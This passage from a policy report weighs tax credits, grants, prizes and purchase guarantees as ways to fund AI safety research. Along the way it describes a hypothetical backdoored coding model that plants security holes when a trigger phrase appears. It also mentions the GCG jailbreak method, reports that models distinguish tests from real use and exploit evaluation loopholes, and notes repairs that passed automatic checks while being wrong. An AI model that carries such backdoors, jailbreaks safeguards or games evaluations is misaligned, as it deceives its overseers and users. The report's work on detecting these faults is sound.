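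In *Do Tax Credits Stimulate R&D Spending?*, Rao (2016) used confidential US tax returns from 1981 to 1991 and isolated the changes in each company's credit rate that came from Congress changing the rules. In *Tax Credits and Small Firm R&D Spending*, Agrawal, Rosell and Simcoe (2014) studied small Canadian companies that gained access to a more generous, refundable credit in 2004. In *The Effectiveness of R&D Tax Credits*, Thomson (2017) compared industries across countries, relying on the different tax treatment of spending on equipment and staff.

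Two teams studied a British reform of August 2008 that doubled the size limits below which a company could claim the more generous of the country's two research reliefs. The limit on assets, for example, rose from €43 million to €86 million. Guceri and Liu (2019), in *Effectiveness of Fiscal Incentives for R&D*, compared medium-sized companies with large ones before and after the change.

In *Do tax incentives increase firm innovation?*, Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues (2020) used a regression discontinuity design, which compares companies just above and just below the new limit. A company with €85 million of assets is much like one with €87 million, so the relief probably explains any sudden jump in research at the limit. The researchers sorted companies by their assets in 2007, before most had a reason to adjust them, and checked that companies on either side of the limit had similar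 sales, staff and research before the reform.

Among 5,888 companies with assets between €61 million and €111 million, those just below the eligibility cutoff spent about £60,400 a year more on research after the reform than those just above it. That understates the effect of qualifying, because some companies below the cutoff in 2007 didn't qualify later and some above it did. Correcting for this raises the estimate to about £171,200 a year, compared with average research spending of £74,000 before the reform. As a percentage of the midpoint between the levels with and without qualifying, research spending differed by 107 percent and the cost of research by 27 percent, so the elasticity is about 4.

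Patent filings rose by about 60 percent, and the increase lasted until at least 2015. This is some of the best evidence that a credit can pay for real research, since a company can't get a patent by relabeling other expenses as research. Companies working on related technologies also filed more patents.

The estimate of 4 calls for caution, though, because only 329 of the companies did any research in the three years after the reform. The published version, *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2023), attributes the large effects to companies that had trouble raising money. The 2020 draft estimated an elasticity of 1.3 for companies without that problem.

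*How effective are R&D tax incentives?* (Appelt, Bajgar and colleagues, 2025) is the study that bears most directly on frontier developers. It combines research surveys and tax records from 19 countries for 2000 to 2021 to explain why studies of individual companies find much bigger effects than studies of whole economies. One reason is that fewer than half of the companies doing research in a typical country and industry receive the relief. Studies of whole economies usually assume that all of them do, so they underestimate its effect.

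The other reason is that companies respond very differently. For small and medium-sized companies that do relatively little research, the elasticity was above 1.5. It was 1.1 lower for large companies and 0.8 lower for companies that spend heavily on research relative to their size. Subtracting both differences gives an elasticity of about zero for companies in both groups. Appelt and colleagues also found that large companies take longer to adjust, but their long-run response was still much smaller.

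| Study | Companies | Elasticity | Extra research per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao | American, 1981–1991 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Small Canadian, 2000–2007 | 0.7 to 4.6 | Not estimated |
| Guceri and Liu | British, medium-sized | 1.6 | About 1 |
| Dechezleprêtre and colleagues | British, near the size limit | About 4 | 2.1 for the whole scheme |
| Thomson | Industries in several countries | 0.5 | Not estimated |
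| Appelt and colleagues | 19 countries, 2000–2021 | 0.5 overall | 0.6 |

The British figure of 2.1 combines figures of 3.9 and 2.9 for the two forms of small-company relief with 1.5 for large companies. For large companies, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues assumed an elasticity of 1.1 rather than measuring it, using the lowest value that their data on smaller companies allowed.

American forecasts have a similar weakness. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026), calculates that the existing credit cuts the cost of research by 8.6 percent. It applies elasticities from 1 to 4 and concludes that the credit raises research by 8.6 to 34.3 percent. But the highest elasticities come from companies much smaller than those with at least $250 million in revenue, which claimed 85 percent of the credit by value in 2013. At Appelt and colleagues'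 overall elasticity of 0.5, the credit would raise research by about 4 percent.

### Relabelling

All these numbers are too high if companies qualify by relabelling existing expenses as research. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) measured how often this happens. Under China's InnoCom programme, a company whose research spending exceeds a set share of its sales can pay corporate tax at 15 percent instead of the standard 25. Since 2008 the share has been 3 percent for large companies, 4 percent for medium-sized ones and 6 percent for small ones. A company just below its threshold can save a great deal of tax by reporting slightly more research spending.

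Many Chinese companies reported research spending at or just above the programme's thresholds, and in 2011 the programme raised reported research spending by 25 percent among large companies. But accounting rules in China list research as a type of administrative expense, and other administrative expenses dropped sharply at the thresholds, as they would if companies were relabelling them as research. Chen and colleagues modelled the choice between doing research and relabelling, fitted the model to tax returns, and estimated that 24.2 percent of reported research spending was relabelled. The rest was real and made companies more productive.

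Rao and Simcoe treat this as a likely upper limit for countries with weaker incentives and better audits. That limit is doubtful for a safety credit, because Chinese companies had to report office costs as research, while an AI developer would only have to report one kind of research as another, often done by the same people on the same chips. The safety credit also offers a bigger incentive, at 25 percent, than the existing American credit, which has an effective rate of about 8 percent.

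In the $100 million example with an elasticity of 1, suppose half of the reported $25 million increase is other spending relabelled as research. The Treasury still pays $31.25 million but gets only $12.5 million of new research, so new research per dollar of credit falls from 0.8 to 0.4. With a credit on the increase alone, it falls from 4 to 2. A base limits how much spending earns the credit, but every relabelled dollar above it still earns the full credit.

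In one simulation, Chen and colleagues found that an all-or-nothing threshold can work better than an ordinary credit when relabelling is common, because the tax authority can concentrate its audits on fewer companies. But a threshold would bring back the cliff in the proposal by Americans for Responsible Innovation, along with the odd incentives it creates. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, the government could audit every large claim closely under an ordinary credit.

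### The orphan drug credit

The Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which Arbel cites as a model, is the closest precedent for a safety credit. In the decade before the Act, companies brought only 10 drugs for rare diseases to market. Some firms had shelved promising drugs because the trials would cost more than the sales would bring in.

The credit originally covered 50 percent of the cost of clinical trials, which test a drug on people. The law first required companies to show that their drug would be unprofitable, but this was so difficult and expensive that few responded. Since Congress changed the rule in 1984, a disease has qualified if it affects fewer than 200,000 Americans. The company sends evidence of the number of patients to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether to designate the drug as an orphan. Only testing costs after designation count, according to *The Role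 of the U.S. ODTC in Pharmaceutical M&A Valuation*, a guide from the tax consultancy Leyton. The 2017 tax law cut the rate to 25 percent, the rate Haykel proposes for AI safety.

Besides the credit, the FDA's decision gives the company a waiver of the application fee, a chance at federal grants, and seven years in which the agency won't approve a competitor's version of the same drug for that disease. Medical Xpress (2023) reported that orphan drugs rose from 5 percent of new drugs in the late 1980s to 43 percent in 2023. The article also describes faster approval and smaller, shorter trials, which cut costs much as a credit does.

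Industry and patient groups tend to give the credit most of the praise. Global Genes' *New White Paper from BIO, NORD, and EY* presents a study by a biotechnology trade group, a patient organisation and an accounting firm. It compares the fewer than 40 rare-disease drugs approved before the Act with a record year for approvals in 2014. That comparison attributes all the benefits of the other incentives, and of thirty years of progress in biology, to the credit.

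Yin (2006), in *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization?*, made a more careful estimate by comparing rare diseases with diseases that were uncommon but not rare enough to qualify, before and after the Act. Yin found that the Act raised the annual number of new clinical trials for established rare diseases by 68 percent, so 68 of every 168 trials were due to the Act. If every trial cost the same and the credit paid for half, each dollar of credit would have bought about 81 cents of extra trials, which is close to the result for an elasticity of 1.

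Yin attributes the increase mainly to the credit because most orphan drugs already had patents, which protect a company better than the seven-year exclusivity period. That is plausible, but the credit and the exclusivity period began together, so the study can't separate their effects. The 2017 cut is a better test of the credit's effect because it halved the credit and left the exclusivity period unchanged. Yang's 2022 Emory University thesis, *The Association Between the Orphan Drug Tax Credit Reduction*, found that the cut was associated with fewer orphan drugs in development. This supports Yin's explanation, though one thesis is modest evidence of cause.

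Yin's results also contain two warnings for AI safety. For very rare diseases, trials increased only in the first years after the Act, probably because companies were finishing drugs they had already shelved. The increase lasted only for the more common of the rare diseases. Yin (2008), in *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation*, explains that a credit lowers the cost of research but doesn't raise the revenue from it, so it has less effect where there is little revenue to earn. Safety research that customers never notice has the same problem, so a safety credit could produce a burst of papers from half-finished projects and then very little.

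The other warning is that companies can exploit the definition of what qualifies. Some divided a common disease into narrow subtypes, each with fewer than 200,000 patients, and claimed the credit for one of them. Yin calls this balkanisation and estimates that it accounts for about a quarter of the trials that the Act generated. It was most common for diseases with slightly more than 200,000 patients. Doctors also prescribed the resulting drugs far more often than the number of patients in the approved subtypes would explain, which suggests that companies were selling to the wider market. This happened even though the rule relied on counting patients, which is much easier than judging whether a project is about safety.

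### How far the results apply to frontier developers

Nobody has measured how safety research responds to its price, so any figure for frontier developers is a judgement. The strongest results in the literature come from companies that had good projects and couldn't pay for them, whereas frontier developers can raise billions of dollars from investors.

Appelt and colleagues found that research incentives had stronger effects among young companies, and Ignaszak, Robbins and Sedlacek (2025) calculated that a dollar of these incentives raises economic growth most when it goes to them. Appelt and colleagues interpret their result as a sign that young companies have difficulty raising money. It therefore applies better to a start-up that builds safety tests than to OpenAI, even though some developers are young and lose money.

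Developers are short of skilled staff and chips, and a credit creates neither in the short run. The economist Austan Goolsbee warned in 1998 that when scientists are scarce, public support for research may mostly raise their pay. Suppose the $100 million budget all goes to salaries, and the credit raises it to $125 million but also raises pay by 10 percent. The larger budget buys what $113.6 million would have bought before, so the extra research per dollar of lost revenue falls from 0.8 to 0.44.

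In the earlier example of chip time diverted from paying customers, the real cost was the lost sales, and a 25 percent credit covered only a tenth of it. If that were true of the whole safety budget, an elasticity of 1 would raise spending from $100 million to $110 million. The credit would cost $27.5 million, so each dollar of credit would buy about $0.36 of extra research spending.

There are also reasons to expect a larger response than the zero Appelt and colleagues estimate. Their estimate is for total research, but a safety credit can work if a developer only moves money to safety from other research, as Arbel argues happened with the orphan drug credit. A developer with a $1 billion research budget that spends 6 percent on safety could raise its safety budget by a quarter by moving $15 million, less than 2 percent of what it spends on everything else. Rao's study found some evidence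 that American companies favour research that qualifies for the credit over research that doesn't, although some of that shift could be relabelling. Rao and Simcoe also cite evidence that research responds more strongly to its cost than later product development does.

An elasticity between 0.3 and 1 seems reasonable for planning. If the credit covered all spending, each dollar of credit would buy between 28 and 80 cents of safety research, before any loss to relabelling or higher pay. Forecasts that use 2 or more for these companies rely on evidence from very different companies.

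### What to record from the start

Researchers still know little about the general research credit, largely because the available data are old. The Congressional Research Service had to rely on public IRS figures from 2013 and 2014 in its 2026 report, and Rao's study appeared 25 years after the last tax return it used. If a safety credit expired after ten years, as Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes, Congress would have to decide whether to renew it long before a study with a similar delay was ready.

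Before making a first claim, developers should report at least two years of past safety spending under the new definition. Without those figures, nobody can tell whether the credit increased spending or spending was already rising. Britain's reform also shows why it helps to group companies using data from before the rules took effect.

Chen and colleagues detected relabelling only because the tax returns also listed other expenses. Developers should therefore report all their research spending by category, including capability, reliability and product work as well as safety. If safety spending rises by $40 million in the year that reliability spending falls by $40 million, an auditor would know to check whether reliability work had been relabelled as safety work.

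**Hours as well as dollars.** Staff hours and chip hours would show whether a larger budget bought more research or just more expensive researchers.

The British researchers couldn't see whether companies that did no research would have qualified for the more generous relief, which complicated their estimates. To avoid a similar gap, Congress could require every frontier developer to file the same report, whether or not it claims the credit.

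The British study used patents to check its spending figures, but safety teams mostly publish papers and software, so patents would miss much of their work. Instead, reviewers who don't know which projects received the credit could grade a sample of projects and record whether other developers adopted the methods. A few years later, a check like Yin's use of prescription data could show whether a "safety" tool ended up mainly as a product feature.

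Even with good records, there would be too few frontier developers to compare those on either side of a British-style size limit, though that method could work for start-ups. The government could compare topics instead. If the law listed 20 eligible topics, the Treasury could draw 10 by lottery to qualify in the first year and let the rest qualify two years later. With six developers, that would give 120 company-topic pairs to compare. Developers might postpone work on the later topics until it qualified, which would exaggerate the credit's measured effect and delay useful research, so the most urgent topics should stay out of the lottery.

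The first results will probably understate what the credit can do. Blandinières and Steinbrenner, who pooled the results of many studies in a meta-analysis, concluded that uncertainty about a tax incentive's criteria, payment or duration is likely to weaken it in the short run. A new safety credit would face all three kinds of uncertainty, so an evaluation should cover at least four or five years.

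Confidentiality rules could still keep the findings from the public. The British tax authority let researchers publish figures only for groups above a minimum number of companies, and a similar rule would hide almost everything about an industry with so few members. Congress could avoid this by requiring each developer that claims the credit to consent to publication of at least its total safety spending, its hours and the amount it received.

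## Using grants, prizes and purchase guarantees

An ordinary tax credit does little for a company that owes no tax. It is also a poor way to get a particular result, because the company chooses the project, and it pays too little when no one will buy the result.

In these cases the government can pay for the research in advance, or promise to pay for the result.

### Grants to small companies

Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), which Congress created in 1982, is the main federal programme that pays small companies to do research. Eleven agencies must set aside 3.2 percent of their external research spending for it, and they awarded $4.4 billion in fiscal year 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026). In April 2026 Congress renewed the programme until September 2031.

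A company first applies for a small grant to show that its idea can work, then for a larger one to develop it. The limits are now $305,000 and $2 million, according to Issues in Science and Technology (2026). The government takes no shares in the company.

Some of the best evidence on these grants comes from the Energy Department, which ranks the applicants in each competition. *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019) compared companies just above and just below the cutoff between 1995 and 2013. A first grant of up to $150,000 raised a company's later patents, weighted by citations, by about 250 percent, its staff numbers by 19 percent and its revenue by 15 percent. An earlier paper, *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017), found that a first grant roughly doubled a company's chance of raising venture capital.

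The second grants, of up to $1 million, did much less. They doubled the weighted patent count, about a tenth of the first grants' effect per dollar, and had no measurable effect on staff or revenue. Howell partly explains this in NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*. Almost 40 percent of first-round winners never applied for the second grant, and these were disproportionately companies with venture capital. The rules barred a company from changing its strategy or being mostly investor-owned, so many of the most promising companies left the program.

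The usual problem with small-business grants is that some companies come to depend on them. At the Energy Department, each earlier award a company had won reduced the effect of its next award on patenting by 20 percent. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) found a related problem in one of two kinds of competition that the Air Force ran side by side. In that kind, officials specified the product they wanted, such as a replacement for silver paint on aircraft. Winning raised a company's chance of getting another small-business award but had no positive effect on innovation. In the other kind, companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need, and winning raised the chance of a later military contract outside the small-business programme by 11.4 percentage points and the chance of venture funding by 12 points.

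Writing in Issues in Science and Technology, three researchers who took part in official reviews of the programme defend repeat winners. They argue that defence work takes years to learn, and they point out that small-business winners attract more than $4 of other Pentagon money for each dollar of these awards. But good contractors might have won that money anyway. The Air Force study is better evidence because it compares winners with similar firms that lost.

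For AI safety, these results support giving many small first grants to new companies, through calls that name a problem and leave the method open. An agency could ask for better ways to tell whether a model behaves differently when nobody is testing it, without specifying the kind of tool. But I expect a smaller effect than the Air Force got.

Howell and colleagues think the open awards worked partly because winners could adapt products they were already developing for private customers. Developers of a safety tool with no private market would lack this second source of income.

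The grants are also small compared with the cost of AI research. At $3 an hour per chip, the full $305,000 would rent about 140 chips for a month. That is enough to study small public models, but not models near the frontier, and a grant can't buy access to a developer's unreleased systems. The 2026 law added awards of up to $30 million for companies that have already won a second grant. Companies must match the award dollar for dollar with new private capital or other federal funds, so a company whose tool has no customers would probably need matching funds from another agency.

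### Prizes

With a prize, the government doesn't have to guess which method will work. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, is the closest precedent for AI safety. Contestants built systems that find and repair security flaws in software without human help. DARPA (2024) announced that seven of the 42 entrants had reached the final and won $2 million each. The top three finalists then won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million.

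For the final, the organisers hid 63 flaws, most of them artificial, in widely used open-source programs. The systems ran without human help for about 143 hours. Together they found 86 percent of the flaws and repaired 68 percent, up from 37 and 25 percent in the semifinal a year earlier, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

A team earned up to 2 points for an input that triggered a flaw and up to 6 for a working repair. Late answers earned as little as half, and wrong ones reduced the team's score. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), written partly by contestants and organisers, describes a problem with the semifinal rules. A team could get credit for a repair only if its own system had first triggered the flaw, which hurt systems that were good at repairing flaws but poor at finding them. The organisers dropped this rule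 for the final and ran three unscored practice rounds.

Reliability explained most of the gap between the finalists. Three teams' systems failed badly partway through, and one program in the contest needed about a terabyte of disk space to build. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that applied ordinary techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. This is a better result for a government that wants a working tool than for one that wants a new idea.

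When a prize fails, it is usually because contestants satisfy the judges without solving the problem. When Zhang and colleagues gave the same flaws to two standard coding agents, experts found that 38 and 46 percent of the repairs that passed every automatic check were wrong. Some stopped a program from crashing but left the underlying fault in place. Even the two highest-scoring teams got 16 and 21 percent of their repairs wrong. A safety prize that relied on automatic scoring would pay for a lot of bad work, so safety prizes need a budget for expert judges.

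A prize also ends before anyone has to use the result. The finalists had to release their code, but their systems ran on cloud clusters and cost hundreds of dollars per challenge. A volunteer who maintains a small program needs a tool that runs on one machine. DARPA and a partner agency added $1.4 million for teams that could show they had deployed their systems in critical infrastructure, according to The Record (2025). The Linux Foundation's security group, OpenSSF, now hosts two of the tools.

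Anthropic, Google and OpenAI contributed model credits and advice but did not compete. A $4 million prize can attract university teams and small companies, but it is too small to change what a frontier developer does.

A U.S. Senate bill, the *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026), could fund safety prizes. The NSF would award at least $1 million to each winner and could go above $50 million. For each contest, it would have to publish a precise problem, measures of success and a way to validate the results. Safety and interpretability appear in the last of 16 categories, and the NSF could skip that category. The only contest it would have to run is on cancer, with at least $10 million for each winner.

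The AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026 provides no money of its own. The NSF could ask other agencies, companies and charities to contribute, but it couldn't consider their support when choosing winners. The bill has no similar rule for choosing problems, so a developer could pay for a contest on a safety problem it has nearly solved. An earlier version failed in 2024, according to FedScoop's *Lawmakers take another shot at NSF-run prizes*. AIP's bill tracker, *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026), lists no action on the new version since its introduction in February. The Future of AI Innovation Act, which other senators introduced that month, also includes prizes, but mainly for combining AI with fields such as quantum technology, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*.

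### Advance purchase commitments

An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet, at a set price, if it meets a specified standard. Unlike a prize, it pays for each unit people use. In July 2020, for example, the US government agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of a Covid-19 vaccine, but only if regulators allowed its use.

The best-known commitment covers vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia in young children. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation put up $1.5 billion. Manufacturers whose vaccines met the standard received $3.50 a dose on top of a price of at most $3.50, until their share of the fund ran out. They then had to keep supplying poor countries at the lower price for the rest of a ten-year contract.

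The effect of the advance market commitment for pneumococcal vaccines is disputed. Supporters point out that poor countries adopted these vaccines faster than the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. Critics such as Médecins Sans Frontières object that Pfizer and GSK had nearly finished their vaccines before the scheme began, so it mostly enriched two large companies. A third manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, didn't qualify until the end of 2019. The scheme probably did more to expand supply than to produce new vaccines.

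The government can write a precise standard for an AI safety tool only if somebody roughly knows how to build it. A purchase guarantee may therefore be better at getting a promising method finished and into use than at producing a breakthrough.

### A worked example: finding hidden faults

In a hypothetical example, a coding model writes secure programs unless a certain phrase appears in the request, in which case it quietly adds a security hole. An attacker could plant this fault by tampering with the training data. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, wants a tool that finds such faults without knowing the phrase. The figures below are illustrative.

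To test the tool, CAISI has outside teams build 100 models with hidden faults and 500 without. To pass, the tool must catch at least 80 of the faulty models and wrongly flag no more than 5 of the others.

The test has to be this large to screen out weak tools. A tool that catches only 70 percent of faults would have about a 2 percent chance of catching at least 80 out of 100, but about a 38 percent chance of catching at least 8 out of 10. The limit on false alarms is just as important. If one model in 100 has a hidden fault and the tool wrongly flags 5 percent of clean models, only about one alarm in seven is real. If it wrongly flags 1 percent, nearly half of the alarms are real.

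The government promises $10,000 for each of the first 2,000 scans, or $20 million in total. Whoever orders the scan pays another $2,000, which covers the cost of running it. A company that expects to spend $12 million on development, and thinks it has a two-in-three chance of passing the test, can expect about $13.3 million in return, so it goes ahead. If it thought its chance was one in two, it would expect only $10 million and decline. If the tool fails, the government pays only for the test.

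The company gets $5,000 of the $10,000 when it delivers a scan and the remaining $5,000 a year later, if the tool passes a second test on new models. For ten years, it must sell further scans for no more than $3,000 each.

The company could still pass the first test with a tool that is nearly useless. Suppose the teams plant every fault by giving an ordinary model extra training, and leave the clean models alone. A tool that only detects extra training would score almost perfectly, but it would miss any fault that entered during the original training and flag every harmless update. To prevent this, CAISI could give the clean models extra training too, have several teams plant faults by different methods, and keep at least one method secret until the test.

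The company might also collect the money by scanning hundreds of near-identical small models. The $2,000 charge discourages this, but a friendly customer could pay it and get the money back another way. The contract should therefore count only distinct models above a certain size. Once the tool is on sale, attackers can buy it and design faults that it misses, so the teams that plant faults for the second test should have a copy too.

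Each such safeguard gives CAISI more power to refuse payment. Investors will discount the $20 million if they think officials might change the requirements, so the contract should set the rules for both tests in advance and send disputes to an outside panel.

### Preferences in federal purchasing

The government also buys AI for its own use, and it could favour safer suppliers. In some open competitions, federal buyers already add 10 percent to a larger company's bid when they compare it with one from a small company in a poor area. Under a similar rule for safety, a certified developer that bid $10.8 million would beat an uncertified rival that bid $10 million, because officials would treat the rival's bid as $11 million. The preference would cost taxpayers an extra $0.8 million.

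Arbel proposes a broader "AI Safety Charter", which would also give developers with a strong safety record faster security clearances, simpler compliance and access to government data for safety research. Faster clearances cost little and could be worth a lot to a company that wants defence work. Under any purchasing preference, however, a developer can sell agencies a specially hardened version of a model and everyone else the ordinary one. The preference would work better if it depended on how the company tests all its models.

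The government can also use its purchasing power to punish caution. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military wouldn't use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A federal appeals court upheld the label in September 2026, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. A company considering whether to seek a purchasing preference for safety has to weigh the chance that a later administration will hold its precautions against it.

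### A tax credit for buyers

Arbel also proposes an "AI Safety Usage Credit" for businesses and individuals who pay for certified AI services. Arbel's example is a 10 percent credit per token, the small unit of text by which developers charge. A business that spent $1 million a year on a certified model would get $100,000 back. Arbel compares this to tax breaks for efficient appliances, which led foreign manufacturers to redesign their products for American buyers. A Chinese or European developer would have to meet the American standard for its customers to get the credit.

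The credit would be expensive because it pays for use rather than research. If Americans spent $100 billion a year on certified models, it would cost $10 billion, a thousand times the maximum Congress provided for CAISI in 2026. The credit favours safer models only while some rivals lack a certificate. Once every leading developer has one, it becomes a general subsidy for AI use, and developers can spend the extra revenue on capability research.

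It also needs a meaningful certificate, which Arbel suggests could cover four properties: resistance to attacks, resistance to deceptive alignment, interpretable reasoning and safeguards against autonomous misuse. Testers can measure resistance to attacks by timing how long skilled attackers take to break a model, although a new attack makes the result out of date. They can test safeguards against misuse in much the same way, but there is no agreed measure of interpretability.

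Solutions to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during tests while pursuing other aims, are the hardest to certify. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that models had become more likely to tell tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because engineers had programmed them to recognise the test, but an AI model might learn to do this without anyone intending it.

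Arbel accepts that a full set of criteria may not exist yet, and would start with common-sense requirements and update them once or twice a year. Such a certificate is possible now if it covers what the developer does. An inspector can check whether the developer gave outside testers access before release, fixed the serious problems they found, monitors for misuse, and reports incidents. The certificate would have to apply to a specific version of the model, and it shouldn't state that the model is safe. State laws already require some of these precautions from large developers, so a 10 percent credit would be a high price for the remaining ones.

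### Awards and recognition

Public recognition costs very little. Arbel proposes a presidential medal for about three organisations a year, on condition that they publish some of their safety methods. The model is the Malcolm Baldrige National Quality Award, which carries no cash prize. Arbel cites an official estimate that the Baldrige award's benefits were about 820 times its costs. Arbel also cites a federal safety recognition scheme whose worksites have injury rates about half their industry's average, but this is weak evidence that the scheme reduces injuries, because safe worksites are the ones that apply.

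Arbel argues that companies can't easily fake prestige. That may be true of a medal that experts award for a discovery, but it is less convincing for the public safety leaderboard Arbel also suggests, because Ren and colleagues found that developers can raise many safety scores simply by training more capable models.

### Comparing the tools

The choice between grants, prizes and purchase guarantees depends largely on how precisely the government can describe what it wants. If it can write a reliable test, a prize or purchase guarantee leaves most of the risk of failure with the companies. A grant is safer when no such test exists, because the agency judges a proposal instead of a score.

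| Tool | Who chooses the research | Who bears the risk of failure | What someone must verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research tax credit | The company | Mostly the company; taxpayers lose the credit | The work was safety research and cost what the company claimed |
| Grant | The company proposes and an agency selects | Taxpayers | The company can do the work and did it |
| Prize | The government sets the goal and entrants choose the method | Entrants | The result meets the goal |
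| Purchase guarantee | The government sets the standard and companies choose the method | The company | The product works and customers really use it |
| Purchasing preference | The company | The company | The supplier meets the standard across its products |
| Buyer credit | The company | The company | The certified version is the one customers use |
| Award | The company | The company | The achievement is real and the company published it |

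## Funding and equipping safety research at universities

Grants suit research whose results can't be specified in advance, and universities do much of that research. Universities also publish more openly than companies, work on problems longer, train future researchers, and can test products they don't sell.

In July 2023 a team led from Carnegie Mellon University published GCG, an automated method for finding strings of text that bypass a chatbot's safeguards. The team developed the strings on open models, which anyone can download, and many also worked on commercial chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A company would rarely publish an attack that works on its own product. GCG has since become a standard safety test, and Ren and colleagues included it in their study of benchmarks.

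Long projects are easier to find at universities because the Pentagon and NSF pay for them. The Pentagon's Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI) funds teams for five years. *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation* (Ventsias, 2026) describes a $7.5 million MURI project that combines machine learning with rule-based reasoning to help AI systems draw more reliable conclusions from complex data. A research director at a frontier developer would struggle to justify a five-year project like this because they have to prepare the next model.

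Training matters because developers, auditors and CAISI all hire from the same small pool of safety researchers. Even a project that finds nothing can train two or three people to run safety experiments. Some companies pay for this training directly. UVA School of Data Science's *As AI Agents Advance, New Fellowship Backs UVA Safety Research* reports that the company Mace AI is funding one doctoral student at the University of Virginia to work on interpretability and safety.

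Limited computing, limited access to models, low pay and slow grants hold universities back. At $3 an hour, a single AI chip costs about $26,000 a year to rent, more than half of a typical doctoral stipend. Anthropic's 2026 safety fellowships for outside researchers advertised pay of $3,850 a week, an annual rate of about $200,000, plus roughly $15,000 a month for computing. Few universities can match that for a professor, let alone a student. NSF aims to answer three quarters of its applicants within six months, and researchers also need time to write the proposal and hire people. Developers may release several models in the meantime, so a proposal to study one system can be out of date before the money arrives.

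### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, 2023

In 2023 NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects, about $1 million each, through Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme devoted to safety. It ran the programme with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

Most of the projects concerned machines that act in the physical world. A Princeton team proposed a monitor that watches a robot or self-driving car and intervenes when it is about to do something unsafe. Virginia Tech and Berkeley worked on power systems. The University of Virginia planned to generate rare but realistic driving situations that make self-driving software fail. Only two of the 11 projects, one at Harvard and one shared by UCLA and the University of Illinois, centred on AI that generates text or other content.

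Many of the teams wanted mathematical guarantees, which partly explains the choice of subjects. An engineer can specify, for example, that a safe car stays a certain distance from pedestrians, and then try to prove that the software meets that requirement. Nobody has written an equivalent rule for whether a chatbot is deceiving someone or helping with a weapon. The programme was still a good use of public money in one respect, because NSF was paying for a topic that developers neglect. Delaney and colleagues found only two company papers on safety by design, which includes formal proofs.

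NSF planned to spend about $20 million over two rounds, with a second deadline in January 2024, but the programme did not become permanent. The government's next attempt has a different main sponsor and a military purpose.

### AI Forge

DARPA and NSF jointly run AI Forge in collaboration with CAISI. The programme carries out a recommendation in the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Plans Research Talent Exchange With DOE's Genesis Mission* reported in October 2026 that AI Forge is a $40 million initiative, nearly four times the size of the 2023 awards.

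In January 2026 eight frontier AI companies met the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies to agree on research problems. DARPA's *AI Forge* lists the 15 challenges that resulted, five each on interpretability, control and robustness against attack. Control here means keeping a system within the limits that people set, even when they don't fully trust it. DARPA justifies the programme much as economists justify any research subsidy, arguing that companies underfund these problems because solving them has no immediate commercial payoff.

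DARPA and NSF plan to revise the list every six months, a pace that few federal grant programmes match and that this field needs. The second version, in *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* by GovSignals, the company that operates the programme's website, adds a fourth area, AI assurance. This area covers how to justify continued trust in a system as conditions change. The new list also includes the control of AI systems that do research and development on their own.

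Universities, AI companies and government agencies belong to a forum administered by Riverside Research, a nonprofit. DARPA began recruiting universities in June 2026. In its request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), DARPA asked each university to submit a single response and to say whether it had ever signed a government subcontract within 30 days of selection. It told universities that wouldn't share intellectual property not to reply. DARPA received nearly 130 responses. It offers companies credibility with national security customers, influence over how the government verifies future AI systems, and help from university researchers.

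**Selection.** GovSignals' *About AI Forge* explains how a university team gets an award:

1. The university joins the forum, and Riverside Research posts a call for proposals.
2. The university submits one abstract of up to five pages, which addresses one challenge.
3. A governing council reads the abstracts and invites some teams to a Pitch Day.
4. The teams present their plans, in person or online, and the council chooses the winners.
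5. Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each winning university.
6. The team works for 12 months and then demonstrates its results to the council.

Limiting each university to one abstract keeps the reviewers' work manageable. With 129 participating institutions, the council would read at most 129 abstracts per cycle. MURI reviewers had to read 451 short papers to choose 20 teams in 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Picks 20 University Teams for $150M MURI Awards*. But the limit is the same for a university with 30 relevant professors as for one with two. The larger university has to hold its own contest first, judged by administrators who may know little about AI safety. Professors can avoid this contest by joining another university's team, which doesn't count against their own university's limit.

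The lead researcher must spend at least 20 percent of their time on the project. Only US citizens and permanent residents can lead or co-lead a project, and every foreign participant, including permanent residents, needs approval before the pitch stage. Students on temporary visas earn more than half of US doctorates in computer science, so the approval requirement adds paperwork for many of the people who would do the experiments.

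**Money and computing.** In June, DARPA told universities it expected awards of $750,000 to $3 million or more. For the first cycle, the cap was $1.5 million for all non-computing costs, including salaries, tuition, travel, subcontractors and the university's overhead.

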